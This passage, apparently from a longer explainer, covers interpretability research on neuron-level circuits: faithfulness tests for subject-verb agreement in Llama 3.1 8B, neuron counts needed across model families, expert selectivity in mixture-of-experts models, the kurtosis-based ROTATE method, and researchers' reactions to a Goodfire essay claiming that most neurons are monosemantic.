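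Ten months before that study, Arora and colleagues asked how many units are needed to reproduce one behaviour of a model. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct verb's lead over the wrong one and selected the neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit. They then held all the other neurons at their average activations. If $m$ is the lead, a circuit's faithfulness is

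$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is held at its average. Suppose the lead is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.95. The team also did the reverse, holding the circuit at its average and leaving everything else alone. If the circuit contains all the neurons that matter, the lead should then disappear.

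In a model with 458,752 neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron twice if it was used at two positions in a sentence. SAE latents did no better.

Earlier studies had found that SAEs needed far fewer units, and Arora and colleagues identified two reasons. One was that those studies had compared latents with the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The architecture gives these coordinates no special role, as with the coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

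The rest of the difference came from how researchers estimated each unit's contribution. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, changes the activations step by step from those for one sentence to those for another and averages the gradient along the way, but its results can be noisy in deep models. The team switched to RelP, which temporarily replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. They used the approximations only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

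This removes one of the main practical arguments for SAEs, at least on this task. But the neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. The three neurons that together identify "social security" would make a very small circuit for that phrase, although each also responds to many other things. The sentences in this task are also short and follow fixed templates, and grammatical number agreement is much simpler than most of what a language model does.

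### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 92.2% came from a single model. To see how sparsity varies with size, inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models, 17 of them dense (with no experts) and six mixture-of-experts models. The pattern described earlier for Gemma 3 held in all four dense families, with the share of neurons needed falling as models grew and the number rising:

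| Family | Weights in the models tested | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest model does, but far more neurons in total, because it has 36 times as many. At one minute per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take more than two years to read the 286,000 neurons for a single token.

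Part of the increase may come from the rule itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss permits a smaller error. The permitted error is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. This makes the comparison somewhat stricter for large models, but it is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

The totals are also less of a problem for someone with a specific question, as the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits show. A model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to preserve everything it might predict at a given position, including grammar, tone and subject matter, but someone investigating why it chose "does" over "do" can ignore most of them. The totals remain a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a whole model.

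inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. The 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons the team had kept. Including them, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. It could manage with 12% if all the neurons were ranked together. The model is still sparse on this count, but less so than the original figure suggests.

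Another objection is that an expert's neurons seem unusually selective only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. A selective neuron here is one whose strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. If a router sends mostly punctuation to one expert, the strongest activations of even an unselective neuron there will fall mostly on punctuation. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of by the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting of the tokens.

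This objection matters more for the claim that neurons are naturally clean than for monitoring the model as it normally runs, because in normal use the router does keep other tokens away from the neuron. The objection may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but inneratom-ai have not run the check on that model. It also cannot explain the audit results for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

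None of these measurements tests whether each neuron carries only one concept, since a model could need 286,000 monosemantic neurons or 1,000 polysemantic ones. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly, and have asked Goodfire to point out any mistakes in their work.

### Other texts and smaller pieces

A survey's results also depend on the texts the model reads. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying harder ones, such as nonsense, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary web pages may fail then. This is a real possibility, since BERT's coordinates seemed to have different meanings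 in different datasets.

testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This would be a good addition to the existing tests. If a passage is obviously about Colorado, learning that a Colorado neuron is active adds little.

At least one informal survey reached the opposite conclusion from Cammarata's. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes most MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B as dense and polysemantic, and reports that looking at their activations was usually uninformative. The post describes its results as highly experimental. They may also conflict less with the Goodfire studies than they appear to. A neuron can be weakly active on a large share of text and strongly active on very little, so whether it counts as dense depends on whether the survey includes weak activations.

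Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that avoids the choice of texts by examining a neuron's weights without running the model. It uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. They observed that neurons with one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis when their weights are converted into a score for every token in the vocabulary, because a few tokens stand out and the rest score close to zero. ROTATE searches for rotations of the weights that maximize the kurtosis, and separates the neuron into directions that the team call vocabulary channels.

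Splitting a neuron that promotes two concepts into one unit per concept can raise this measure, but splitting a neuron that promotes a single concept can raise it just as much. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a neuron gives ten tokens about rivers a score of 1 and all other tokens a score of 0. The kurtosis is about 10,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. If the neuron also gives ten tokens about chess a score of 1, the kurtosis falls to about 5,000, and splitting the neuron by topic would produce two units with a kurtosis of about 10,000 each. But a neuron that promotes twenty tokens about rivers also has a kurtosis of about 5,000, and splitting those tokens into two groups of ten would also raise it to about 10,000.

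High kurtosis is useful for finding the parts of a neuron, but it doesn't show whether those parts are separate concepts or parts of one concept. A survey based on vocabulary channels could reasonably report several units in a neuron that Cammarata would say has one main function.

### How other researchers responded

The essay attracted unusual attention for work on single neurons. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the result, which makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

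Several specialists were much less impressed. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. He is more positive about the field in general. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a draft for a 2025 meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, he described the pace of technical innovation as incredible and said that successes were rapidly becoming more common. He also called the essay a hunch before the companion study provided some of the missing measurements.

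Hilton complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of how much researchers understand. The companion study does less to address this complaint, because it mostly describes neurons one at a time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was milder, telling MIT Technology Review that the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall outlook for interpretability.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata has accepted that some people took his claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. He also thinks it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. A survey that examines neurons one at a time can't measure this. Even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function, the model could represent many other concepts only through combinations of neurons, and none of those concepts would appear in the survey.
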